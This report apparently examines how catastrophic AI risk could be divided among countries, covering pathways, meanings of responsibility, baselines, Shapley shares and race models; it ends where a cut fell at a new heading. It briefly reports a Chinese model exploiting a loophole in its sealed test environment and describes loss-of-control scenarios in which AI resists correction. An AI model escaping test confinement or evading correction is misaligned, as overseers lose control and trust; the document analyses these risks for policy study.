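# Attributing catastrophic AI risk to countries: methods, fair comparison and effects on cooperation

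## What attributing AI risk to a country means

Attributing AI risk to countries means assigning each country a share of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a global catastrophe. People usually ask how much of the danger comes from the United States, how much from China, and how much from everyone else. The United States and China come first because their companies build most of the leading AI systems, and each regards the other as the problem, judging by the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

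Public debate about which country adds more to AI risk tends to turn into debate about which country should hold the technology. Republican senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that if killer robots are coming he would rather they were American than Chinese, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. His preference does not address which country makes the danger larger. A commenter in the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* ("x risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival) made the same distinction, saying that people who fear a Chinese win mostly expect a less valuable future under Chinese control and do not claim that American control makes an AI takeover less likely.

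Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, came closer to a claim about each country's share of the risk. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American firms debate. If it isn't, most of today's danger would be in the United States. The columnist who quotes him in Mint's *AI race* is unconvinced, and points to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that exploited a loophole in its sealed test environment. That one incident shows that Chinese systems can fail in the same way, but it is little evidence of how often or how badly they do.

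Even a crude split of AI risk between the United States and China depends heavily on what one counts. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) gives figures for 2022. The AI market was $103.7 billion in the United States and about $40 billion in China, and 28% of the world's top AI researchers came from the United States and 26% from China. Dividing the risk between the two countries by market size gives the United States a share of about 72%, while dividing it by researchers gives about 52%. The figures are old, and neither market size nor the number of researchers measures danger.

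### The basic terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the probability that AI causes or enables harm on a global scale. Extinction risk is the extreme case, the probability that AI leads to the death of every human being. Writers set very different thresholds for "catastrophic". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise. Their threshold was more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparably severe damage to things like democracy. An earlier forecasting tournament that they compare their study with set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina's would meet the $100 billion threshold, since Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*,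 cites an estimate of $125 billion for that hurricane.

Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. That figure cannot be compared directly with someone else's estimate of "doom".

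A pathway is a route to catastrophe, and four of them matter here.

- Loss of control: AI systems act against their makers' intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them.
- Deliberate misuse: people use AI to do mass harm, for example to design a pathogen or to attack power grids.
- War between states: AI starts a war or makes one worse, for instance because commanders lean on machine recommendations under time pressure.
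- Gradual loss of human influence: no single disaster happens, but people hand over so much work and decision-making that they can no longer steer their societies.

Leaders have discussed the war pathway most directly. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is a newer official word for AI). In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or prolonging a war are still lacking. This makes the risk from this pathway hard to estimate, and even harder to divide among countries.

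Saeri and colleagues summarize an argument about gradual loss of influence, roughly as follows: ordinary people have power because economies and states need their labour, thinking and consent, and as AI replaces each of these, strikes, consumer choice and votes lose their force.

A country's contribution to AI risk can differ greatly between pathways. A war needs at least two states. Loss of control would most likely begin with whoever trains or runs the most capable systems, while misuse can begin anywhere someone has access to a capable model.

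In this report, compute means the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Governments have begun to identify frontier models by the amount of compute used to train them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, puts the emerging reference range at about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once such a model is released, people in any country can use it, which complicates any claim that its risks come from one country.

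### Four meanings of "responsible"

A man may be responsible for a fire because he lit it, because he has the hose and can put it out, because he should have known better than to smoke there, or because a court orders him to pay. Debates about AI and countries often switch between these meanings of responsibility, usually without anyone noticing.

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A publishes an open-weight model. A group in country B uses it to design a pathogen, and a supplier in country C sells the group the genetic material without checking who they are.

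If an attack needed contributions from countries A, B and C, then all three caused the harm. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries, contains a real-world version of this problem. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, argues that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous in combination with weak laboratory oversight, materials that cross borders and know-how that spreads online. If removing any one country's contribution would have prevented the disaster, each country can be held responsible for all of it, and the three shares add up to 300%. Dividing responsibility so that the shares total 100% requires a rule, which cannot be derived from the facts of the case.

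A country's *ability to reduce* the risk can differ from its share in causing it. A could have required tests before release, and C could have required checks on customers. A fourth country with almost no causal share in the attack, such as one that makes the machines the supplier uses, might have prevented it more cheaply than either.

*Blame* depends on what each government knew and what could fairly have been expected of it. If the company in A tested its model carefully and nobody could have foreseen the danger at the time, A deserves little blame even though it contributed a good deal.

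*Legal liability* needs a rule in force and someone entitled to invoke it, but the law can impose it without causation. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that when one leading AI company causes a catastrophe that it cannot pay for, all the other leading companies should cover the rest, even if they played no part in it. States have duties too, and those can exist before any harm occurs. The law paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a technology with potential existential risk obliges every state to keep assessing the danger and to license and supervise the activity, even while scientists disagree about the threat. A state with a tiny share of the world's AI could breach that duty while the state with the largest share fulfils it.

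The Delphi study is careful, but it still blends some of these meanings. Saeri and colleagues break responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence. Capability and causal influence match two of the four meanings above. Obligation concerns what an actor ought to do in the future, so it is closely related to blame and liability but distinct from both. They define causal influence in two ways. In their introduction, it belongs to whoever allows the harm by failing to act, and in their results, it is the extent to which an actor causes or contributes to the harm. A regulator who stands by has causal influence under the first definition but perhaps not under the second.

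Experts gave a single score from 1 to 5 that covered both causing the danger and having a duty to deal with it, so the score does not show how much each contributed. Governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 on most risks, while companies that supply computing power scored comparatively low. That is some evidence against dividing AI risk among countries by where data centres are located, but the combined score does not settle the question.

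### What an attribution is for

Attributing AI risk to a country has at least four uses, and a number that works for one can be useless or misleading for another.

*Sharing the cost of safety work* is the use that most needs numerical shares. They have to add up to 100% to cover the bill exactly, but they can be fairly rough as long as the payers accept the formula. Friedman proposes such a formula for companies. Each would pay according to its riskiness, which one could approximate from its compute, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. He wants safer firms to pay less, but those three inputs measure size, so a firm that made its models much safer without making them smaller would save nothing unless the formula also had a term for safety. World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes tradable permits for compute,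 with the auction revenue paying for audits and safety research in countries that lack them, but warns that "Compute is not harm". The Oxford paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) cautions that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the developers and states that hold disproportionate power. This is a reason not to split the bill evenly on the ground that everyone gains from safe AI.

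*Setting treaty duties* requires knowing what each state controls, and often a yes or no is enough. A rule that covers every model above 10²⁶ operations can be written without assigning each state a percentage of the risk. It does require an estimate of what each state's action would achieve, which depends on what other states do. Kyle Chan, the lead contributor to the Brookings essays, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which people with bad intentions move to whichever country's systems have the weakest safeguards. If he is right, a country may achieve little by tightening its rules alone but a lot by doing so together with another, and there is no obvious way to divide the combined gain between them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also lists differences in development level and governance capacity among the obstacles to cooperation,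 so identical duties for every state are unlikely to last.

*Justifying export controls* as a safety measure requires forecasting their effects and showing that total risk falls when China has fewer chips, after accounting for how China responds and what American companies do with their longer lead. Even if China's share of the risk were 30%, cutting off its chips would not necessarily remove 30% of the risk, or reduce it at all. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips, though it allows some sales under licence. According to VOA, the purpose is to keep a technological lead, which is a different aim from reducing catastrophic risk and may conflict with it. The World Internet Conference publication asserts that the controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may harm the countries that impose them. Its writing group comes mostly from Chinese institutions,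 so the claim deserves the same scrutiny as the US government's.

*Assigning blame* requires a standard of conduct and evidence about who met it, and a percentage provides neither. Assigning responsibility also seems to change little by itself. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, compared the risks for which the Delphi experts held companies responsible with the risks that the companies acknowledge, and found no apparent relationship.

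### Published attempts

Many writers say that the United States and China bear a special responsibility for AI risk. Chan writes that the two have "a unique capacity and responsibility" for reducing the danger of misuse by terrorists and criminals, because their laboratories develop the vast majority of top models and they hold the most powerful computing clusters. Qi calls it a special responsibility. Both writers are describing who can and should act, and neither estimates how much of the risk the two countries cause, separately or together. Wasil and Durgin gathered public statements by officials and scientists in both countries about loss of control, misuse and other extreme dangers. They call the two countries the world's leaders in AI development but don't assign them shares of the risk either.

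Searches of preprints, forums, the wider web and news in 2026 turned up no study that divides extinction risk, or catastrophic AI risk in general, among countries by a stated method. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist. They did turn up a few studies that divide something close to it.

The closest precedent for attributing AI risk to a country is a survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and the institute computed the ratio for each respondent. The median share for AI was about 67% if AI progresses rapidly and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. One could ask the same two questions about a country, but the respondents' reasons suggest a problem. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every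 pathway to catastrophe that one free of AI is hard to imagine, and those who gave it a low share rejected that premise. AI development in the United States and China is at least as entangled, through American chip designs, Chinese open-weight models and researchers who move between the two countries.

Two other studies divide risk by calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Shapley values to split the added risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks among the factors that make up an attack. A factor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the factors could be combined. Because the factors multiply, the study works with the logarithm of the risk, which turns products into sums. For example, if one factor doubles the risk and another quadruples it, the total rises eightfold and their shares are one third and two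 thirds. The study found no clear driver among its four main factors.

*CENTRY* (2026) is a model for monitoring the risk of an AI system from three component ratings. It defines the share of component *j* as

*s*ⱼ = (∂*R*/∂*ρ*ⱼ) · *ρ*ⱼ / *R*

where *R* is the system's total risk and *ρ*ⱼ is the component's rating. In words, the share is how fast total risk rises with that rating, times the size of the rating, divided by the total. The shares add up to 1 if doubling every rating also doubles the risk. That is a modelling assumption, and a probability of extinction cannot satisfy it for long, since a 60% chance cannot double.

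Applying either calculation to countries would require a risk function, which gives the probability of catastrophe for every possible set of active countries, such as the United States alone, China alone, both, or both plus Britain. There have been no AI extinctions to fit this function to, so its values have to come from judgment.

Dividing AI risk among countries takes a series of decisions, and their order matters because each one determines what the next can mean. The first step, before collecting any data, is to define the question: which harm, over what period, which contributors, and against what baseline, meaning the imagined world in which a country contributed nothing. The second is to choose a rule for splitting a risk that several countries create jointly. Climate science, banking and epidemiology have rules that could be adapted. The third is to measure compute, research and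 frontier models, and deployment and misuse. The results then need adjusting before anyone can fairly compare a country of 1.4 billion people with one of 5 million. Only then is it worth asking how international law would treat the shares, and whether publishing them would help states cooperate or give them another source of dispute.

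## Deciding which risk, which contributors and which baseline

A country's share of AI risk depends on the pathway to catastrophe, because each pathway has different leading contributors.

The main contributors to the risk of losing control of AI are the developers of the most capable models, and so the countries that host them. A country that only uses other people's models adds little to it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* remarks that most risks may originate in a handful of countries even though the consequences reach everyone.

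If the risk is misuse, the contributors include the companies that publish open-weight models and the states where the attackers live. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme case in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The few people willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves would very probably do so, wherever they lived. The country that made the discovery would have contributed to the disaster, and so would every state that could not stop people within its borders from using it. Countries responsible for controlling dangerous materials can also be contributors. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. A country that hosted such a firm and failed to monitor it would contribute to the risk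 even if it had no AI industry.

Military rivals contribute most to the risk of war. Bostrom worries about technologies that make wars more destructive and favour whoever strikes first. The danger depends on relations between states, so a country with no enemies could own a lot of military AI and add almost nothing to this risk. Gradual loss of human influence has the widest set of contributors, since every country that hands work and decisions to AI contributes to it.

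Anyone who gives a country one share of AI risk as a whole has weighted the pathways, knowingly or not. Suppose loss of control and misuse are the only pathways, and country A accounts for 60% of the risk from loss of control and 20% of the risk from misuse. If loss of control makes up three quarters of the total risk, A's overall share is 50%. If it makes up one quarter, A's share is 30%. Two people who agree on A's share of each risk could differ by 20 points on its overall share because they weight the pathways differently.

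Reporting a share for each pathway is safer, though the pathways overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits two of their categories, one for weapons and one for dangerous capabilities. Adding the two together would count the same disaster twice.

### How contributions combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three ways in which individual efforts can produce a public good, meaning something that everyone enjoys whoever pays for it. If *x*ᵢ is the effort of member *i* of a group, the amount *X* that everyone enjoys can be:

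- the sum of the efforts: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- the weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- the single largest effort, or best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

If three countries' efforts on AI safety are 9, 6 and 2 on some scale, total safety is 17 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If the country at 2 moves up to 3, safety improves under the first two rules and stays the same under the best-shot rule. If the country at 9 moves up to 10, safety under the weakest-link rule does not change. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether a country with a given record looks decisive or irrelevant.

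The sum rule fits gradual loss of influence best because no single country determines the outcome. Each country's adoption of AI adds a little to the loss, much as each country's emissions add to climate change.

Misuse is closer to the weakest-link rule. Attackers can look for the least protected model or the least supervised laboratory, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* compares the problem to disease control, which fails if one region stops watching for outbreaks. Hirshleifer found that groups fall short of the ideal amount of a public good by much less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because the smallest contribution sets the total and the others cannot make up for a member that shirks. However, a state has to be capable of making the effort. Bostrom starts by assuming that states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally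 on their territory, and such a state may be the weakest link against its will.

The risk of losing control of AI systems depends on both safety research and whether developers apply it, and the two follow different rules. Safety research is a best-shot good, since one country's breakthrough could protect everyone. The research group AI Impacts (2016) classified it this way using a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett. Applying the research follows the weakest-link rule among the few developers at the frontier, since a breakthrough protects nobody from a developer who ignores it. A country could therefore lead the world in safety research and still be the most likely place for an accident.

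Hirshleifer finds that groups underprovide best-shot goods even more than goods that follow the sum rule. AI Impacts expects some country to pay for best-shot goods out of self-interest, as with defence against asteroids, provided there is no race. Both can be right, because one country may pay for a good and still buy less of it than the whole world would want.

None of Hirshleifer's three rules suits war very well. Barrett has another category, mutual restraint, for goods that countries provide by *not* doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts applies it to countries that might try to seize the benefits of very advanced AI for themselves. Each country's restraint depends on what it expects of the others, so one cannot measure their contributions separately and add them up. The race effect, the extra risk that rivals create by hurrying each other, is likely to be largest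 in these cases.

### How large the risk is

Published estimates of the risk range from a small fraction of 1% to 25%, but they describe different events over different periods. In September 2026, Axios collected the first four figures in the table, and Saeri and colleagues report the others.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic | Human extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
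| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | Human extinction | Not stated | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Forecasting tournaments | Catastrophe, on a stricter definition than the Delphi panel's | By 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
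| Delphi panel | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | By 2030 | 21.5% |

The figures in the last two rows differ by a factor of at least 60. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since one tournament's threshold for deaths was 800 times the Delphi panel's. Part of it comes from who answered. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with strong records do, and that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. According to Axios, researchers can also use 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

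Data cannot settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. The Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) uses the term Knightian uncertainty for risks like this, whose probabilities nobody can calculate the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. Even a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of such a decade is 90% if the risk is 10% per decade and 99% if the risk is 1%, so it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Some pathways are less uncertain than others, such as cybercrime, which has past cases to study.

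People can discuss each country's share of the risk without agreeing on the total. Suppose an optimist thinks the risk is 1% if all countries carry on and 0.6% if country A stops, while a pessimist thinks it is 20% and 12%. Both think A stopping would remove 40% of the risk. To agree on shares, they need to agree on the ratio of the risk with A absent, with B absent, or with both absent to the risk as things stand.

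This breaks down when the risk is very high. If two countries each create an independent 1% risk, the total is just under 2%, and removing either country roughly halves it. If each creates a 60% risk, the total is 84%, and removing one cuts it by only 24 points, less than a third, because the other would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain will therefore find that removing any single country makes little difference, even if they agree with others about how dangerous the countries are relative to one another.

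Some decisions hardly depend on the size of the total risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to fight Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. In his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing that risk is justified in most of the scenarios he tries, even if future generations are given no weight. If he is right, governments could begin to argue about who pays before they agree on how likely the catastrophe is.

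### Companies, states or blocs

Companies make the most direct decisions about AI risk, such as what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Counting by company also keeps a careful country's average from hiding a careless developer. The drawback is that companies move. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* uses the phrase "regulatory flight" for developers who shift their work to places with lighter rules. After such a move, a count by company would show no change, while a count by state would transfer the developer's whole share to the new host. The count by state is reasonable for deciding who should now supervise the developer, but misleading for judging whether the world has become safer.

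States can bind every developer on their territory, sign treaties and run military programmes. If governments took over AI development, the case AI Impacts analysed in 2016, the state would be the obvious unit for attributing risk. While companies lead, much of a state's contribution is what it allows, and that can change suddenly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, cites a 2023 American order requiring companies that built powerful models to share safety details with the government. When the order lapsed after a change of administration, the government was doing less to manage the risk, although the models themselves had not become more dangerous. The survey also notes that a country could sign a safety agreement and carry on through classified programmes or private companies, which a count of declared state projects would miss.

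Attributing risk to a bloc suits a technology whose parts come from several allied countries. It also avoids deciding whether a laboratory in Britain with an American owner counts as British or American. But most blocs have no government that can take responsibility for them, and a bloc's total doesn't show which member has the loosest controls, though that member matters most under the weakest-link rule.

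The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the best evidence so far on whom experts hold responsible. The researchers recruited people from 37 countries who had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions, and surveyed them in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. They scored the responsibility of seven kinds of actor for each risk: developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialized models, firms that deploy AI, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users, and people who are affected without using AI themselves.

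Experts gave general-purpose developers high scores because developers choose a model's design, and a fix at that point can prevent many kinds of harm downstream. One expert compared this to social media, where users share falsehoods but the platform is best placed to intervene. Governance actors scored high because governments have to protect the public when companies' incentives conflict with doing so. A dissenter, writing about discrimination, argued that if knife-makers carried more responsibility than the people who stab, the makers would end up selling blunt knives.

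None of the seven kinds of actor in the study is a country. The results support counting both a country's developers and its government, but they can't be used to compare American developers with Chinese ones. The panel was also poorly suited to that comparison, since 167 of the 211 members who gave a region were in North America or Europe and only 17 were in Asia. A larger panel might not help much. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement about responsibility as mostly about values, which further data would not resolve.

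A sensible compromise is to record contributions by company, add them up by home state, and list each government's own conduct separately. Including a company in its home state's total does not make the state legally responsible for the company's conduct, which is a question for international law.

### The baseline

A contribution is the difference between two scenarios, so its size depends on which scenario is the baseline. One of the Delphi experts gave the example of formulas that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some of these formulas overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. Such a formula causes deaths compared with a perfect test, but the harm is much less clear compared with an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance might not cover.

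*No AI activity* is the simplest baseline. It removes all of a country's AI work and requires no judgment about what the country ought to have done, which suits questions about pure causation. The Australian Treasury lecture treats the probability of extinction as a function δ(*A*, *D*), which rises with the stock of dangerous capability *A* and falls with defensive capacity *D*. This baseline removes a country's contribution to both. Without AI work in the United States, the world would have fewer frontier models but also less research on controlling them. A country with a large AI industry could therefore in principle have a negative contribution to risk, though the lecture gives a reason to doubt that this is common, because companies profit from capability while much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and future generations.

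*Activity with reasonable precautions* suits questions of blame because it counts only the risk that a country could have avoided by taking proper care. The Delphi study contains a version of this comparison for the world as a whole. Experts estimated risks for a future in which governments and organizations add no new safeguards against AI risk, and for one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. With those efforts, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the chance of one from competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. By these estimates, missing precautions account for a little under half of the first risk and more than half of the second. Under this baseline nobody is to blame for the remaining 12% and 7%, which people who never agreed to the technology may find too generous.

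The figures are rough. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, so the experts probably had different safeguards in mind. Dividing the avoidable part of the risk among countries would mean asking the question again for each country, assuming that it took precautions while the others carried on as before.

*Activity replaced by a rival* assumes that if one country stops building AI, a rival will take its place. Suppose the risk is 10% with country A in the lead and would be 8% if A stopped and B replaced it. A's contribution is then 2 percentage points, not 10. If B were more careless and the risk rose to 12%, A's contribution would be minus 2 points, and A could claim that it makes the world safer by racing. B could argue the same about A. If the risk would stay at 10% whichever country stopped, both contributions would be zero, and none of the risk would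 be attributed to either country.

This baseline also draws attention away from who bears the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a leader and a follower racing to build artificial general intelligence, in a case where the winner takes everything and a disaster ruins both. Let *I* be the cost of the investment, π the probability that deployment goes safely, and *D* the loss to each player if it does not. A leader who counts its own possible ruin in full deploys when the prize exceeds

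(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

while a planner who cares about both players would wait until it exceeds

(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π

With *I* = 1, *D* = 10 and π = 0.9, the leader goes ahead for any prize above about 2.2, while the planner does so only above about 3.3. Between those values, the leader acts rationally but imposes a risk that the follower has not accepted. The gap would be wider if more than two countries were exposed.

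The history of the atomic bomb gives the replacement argument some support. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the Second World War, and Bostrom notes that without its spies it would have done so within another year or two. American restraint might therefore have delayed nuclear weapons by only a few years, although the Soviet programme was partly a response to the American one. Bostrom also recalls that many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of Nazi Germany getting the bomb first, and kept working after Germany's defeat. Anyone who uses this baseline should have to show that the rival exists, how soon it would catch up and how careful it would be. A fair version would often hold a country responsible for bringing the danger forward by some years, rather than for all of the danger or none of it.

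### Past and future contributions

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so a past contribution means something a country has already done that raises future risk. Published research and released open-weight models are the clearest cases. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. If a country stopped all AI work tomorrow, everyone else would still have its earlier discoveries, so it could have a large past contribution and almost no future one. Past contributions matter for blame and perhaps for sharing costs, but treaties and export controls can only change future ones.

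Which countries count as contributors also depends on the length of the period. Over five years, the horizon of the Delphi study, they are mostly the countries that lead in AI today. AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that if very advanced AI took decades to arrive, China and India might by then have far larger economies than the United States, and Brazil and Russia might rival its influence. A question precise enough to calculate with therefore has to specify the risk, the contributors, the baseline and the period. One such question is how much lower the probability of losing control of an AI system would be over the next five years if developers in country A adopted a named set of precautions and everyone else carried on as now.

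## Dividing a joint risk between countries: the arithmetic

Splitting a risk between countries first requires a risk function, *v*(*S*), which gives the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period if the countries in the set *S* continue their AI activities and all other countries have none.

The example below is invented, and its numbers do not describe any real country. There are two countries, A and B.

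| Active countries | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A alone | 6% |
| B alone | 4% |
| A and B | 20% |

*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses a function of the same form to divide damages among people who have jointly injured someone. The function comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how to share the results of a common activity. It requires only that people caused something together, even if they didn't cooperate, so it suits rivals as well as partners. In a lawsuit, the court knows the total damage and only has to estimate what some of the people would have done without the others. With AI, even the 20% total is a guess. Each combination of countries also needs its own guess, and there are 7 combinations for three countries and 1,023 for ten.

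### Four answers from the same numbers

A country's stand-alone contribution is the risk it would create if it were the only one active. That is 6 percentage points for A and 4 for B, which add up to half of the 20-point joint risk.

A country's removal contribution is the fall in total risk if it stopped and the other carried on. Without A, the risk would drop from 20% to 4%, so A's removal contribution is 16 percentage points. Without B, it would drop to 6%, so B's is 14. A government deciding whether to stop on its own needs this number, but the two contributions can't be used as shares of the total risk because they add up to 30 points, or 150% of it.

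The Shapley share, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages a country's added risk over every possible order, as the cyberattack study did for the factors in an attack. With two countries there are only two orders. If A goes first, it adds 6 points and B then adds 14. If B goes first, it adds 4 and A then adds 16. The averages are 11 for A and 9 for B, which sum to 20. For any number of countries *n*, country *i*'s share is

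φᵢ = Σ [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that includes *i*, and *s* is the number of countries in *S*. There are *n*! possible orders, and the first bracket is the fraction of them in which *i* arrives just after the other members of *S*.

A proportional share divides the total risk in proportion to some measured input, without using the risk function. Suppose, again with invented figures, that A has 75 units of compute and B has 15. A then gets 83% of the risk, or 16.7 points, and B gets 17%, or 3.3 points. Real compute figures depend on whose data centres one counts.

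| Rule | A | B | Sum | A's points as a share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 6 | 4 | 10 | 30% |
| Shapley | 11 | 9 | 20 | 55% |
| Removal | 16 | 14 | 30 | 80% |
| Proportional to compute | 16.7 | 3.3 | 20 | 83% |

Two officials could accept every number in the risk function and still report A's share as 30% and 83%.

A can fairly object to the division by compute. It assigns A 16.7 points, although only 16 would disappear if A stopped, and it assigns B 3.3, less than the 4 that B would create alone. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call a division of damages acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. If a fair objection is that someone else bears less than the harm they would have done alone, then A should bear between 6 and 16 points. A's Shapley share is the midpoint of that range.

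### The race effect

The rules disagree because 10 of the 20 points belong to neither country alone:

*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) = 20 − 6 − 4 = 10

The remaining 10 points are the race effect. The stand-alone rule leaves them out, and the removal rule counts them twice, once for each country. Game theorists call this kind of remainder a dividend, a term the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1959. As Dehez (2015) recounts in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, Harsanyi showed that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the countries that produce it together. So A gets its own 6 points plus 5 from the race effect, and B gets its own 4 plus the other 5.

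An equal split is only one option. Splitting the race effect in proportion to stand-alone risk gives A 12 points and B 8, while splitting it in proportion to compute gives A about 14.3 and B 5.7. The compute split at least leaves each country's own risk with that country and uses compute only for the part that can't clearly be attributed to either one.

(Subtracting 6 and 4 is slightly too simple. Two unrelated risks of 6% and 4% combine to 9.76%, because both disasters might happen, so the excess is really 10.24 points. The correction hardly matters here, but it would if each country's own risk were 50%.)

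*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of why rivals make each other more dangerous. In it, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

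In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when these balance, at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*)

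or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, the risk falls to zero.

The risk is higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, it is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, about 56% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everybody knows everyone's. A close rival tempts the leader to cut corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom beats four others.

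In this model, a team with no rivals gains nothing by skimping on safety, so it would take every precaution. Each team's stand-alone contribution is therefore zero, and the whole danger is race effect. The model can explain the 10 points of race effect in the example, but the stand-alone contributions of 6 and 4 need some other explanation, such as carelessness, or not knowing how to make a powerful system safe however much time one has.

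The model also gives every team the same enmity and draws their capabilities from the same range, so it gives no basis for blaming one team more than another for the race. Armstrong and his co-authors mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. Until someone can estimate how enmity differs between real countries, simplicity is the only strong reason to split the race effect equally.

A country can also contain several teams. If A has five companies competing with each other, they would race even if B did not exist, and A's 6 points already include the extra risk from that race. A's government could reduce that risk without a treaty.

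### "If we stop, they will build it anyway"

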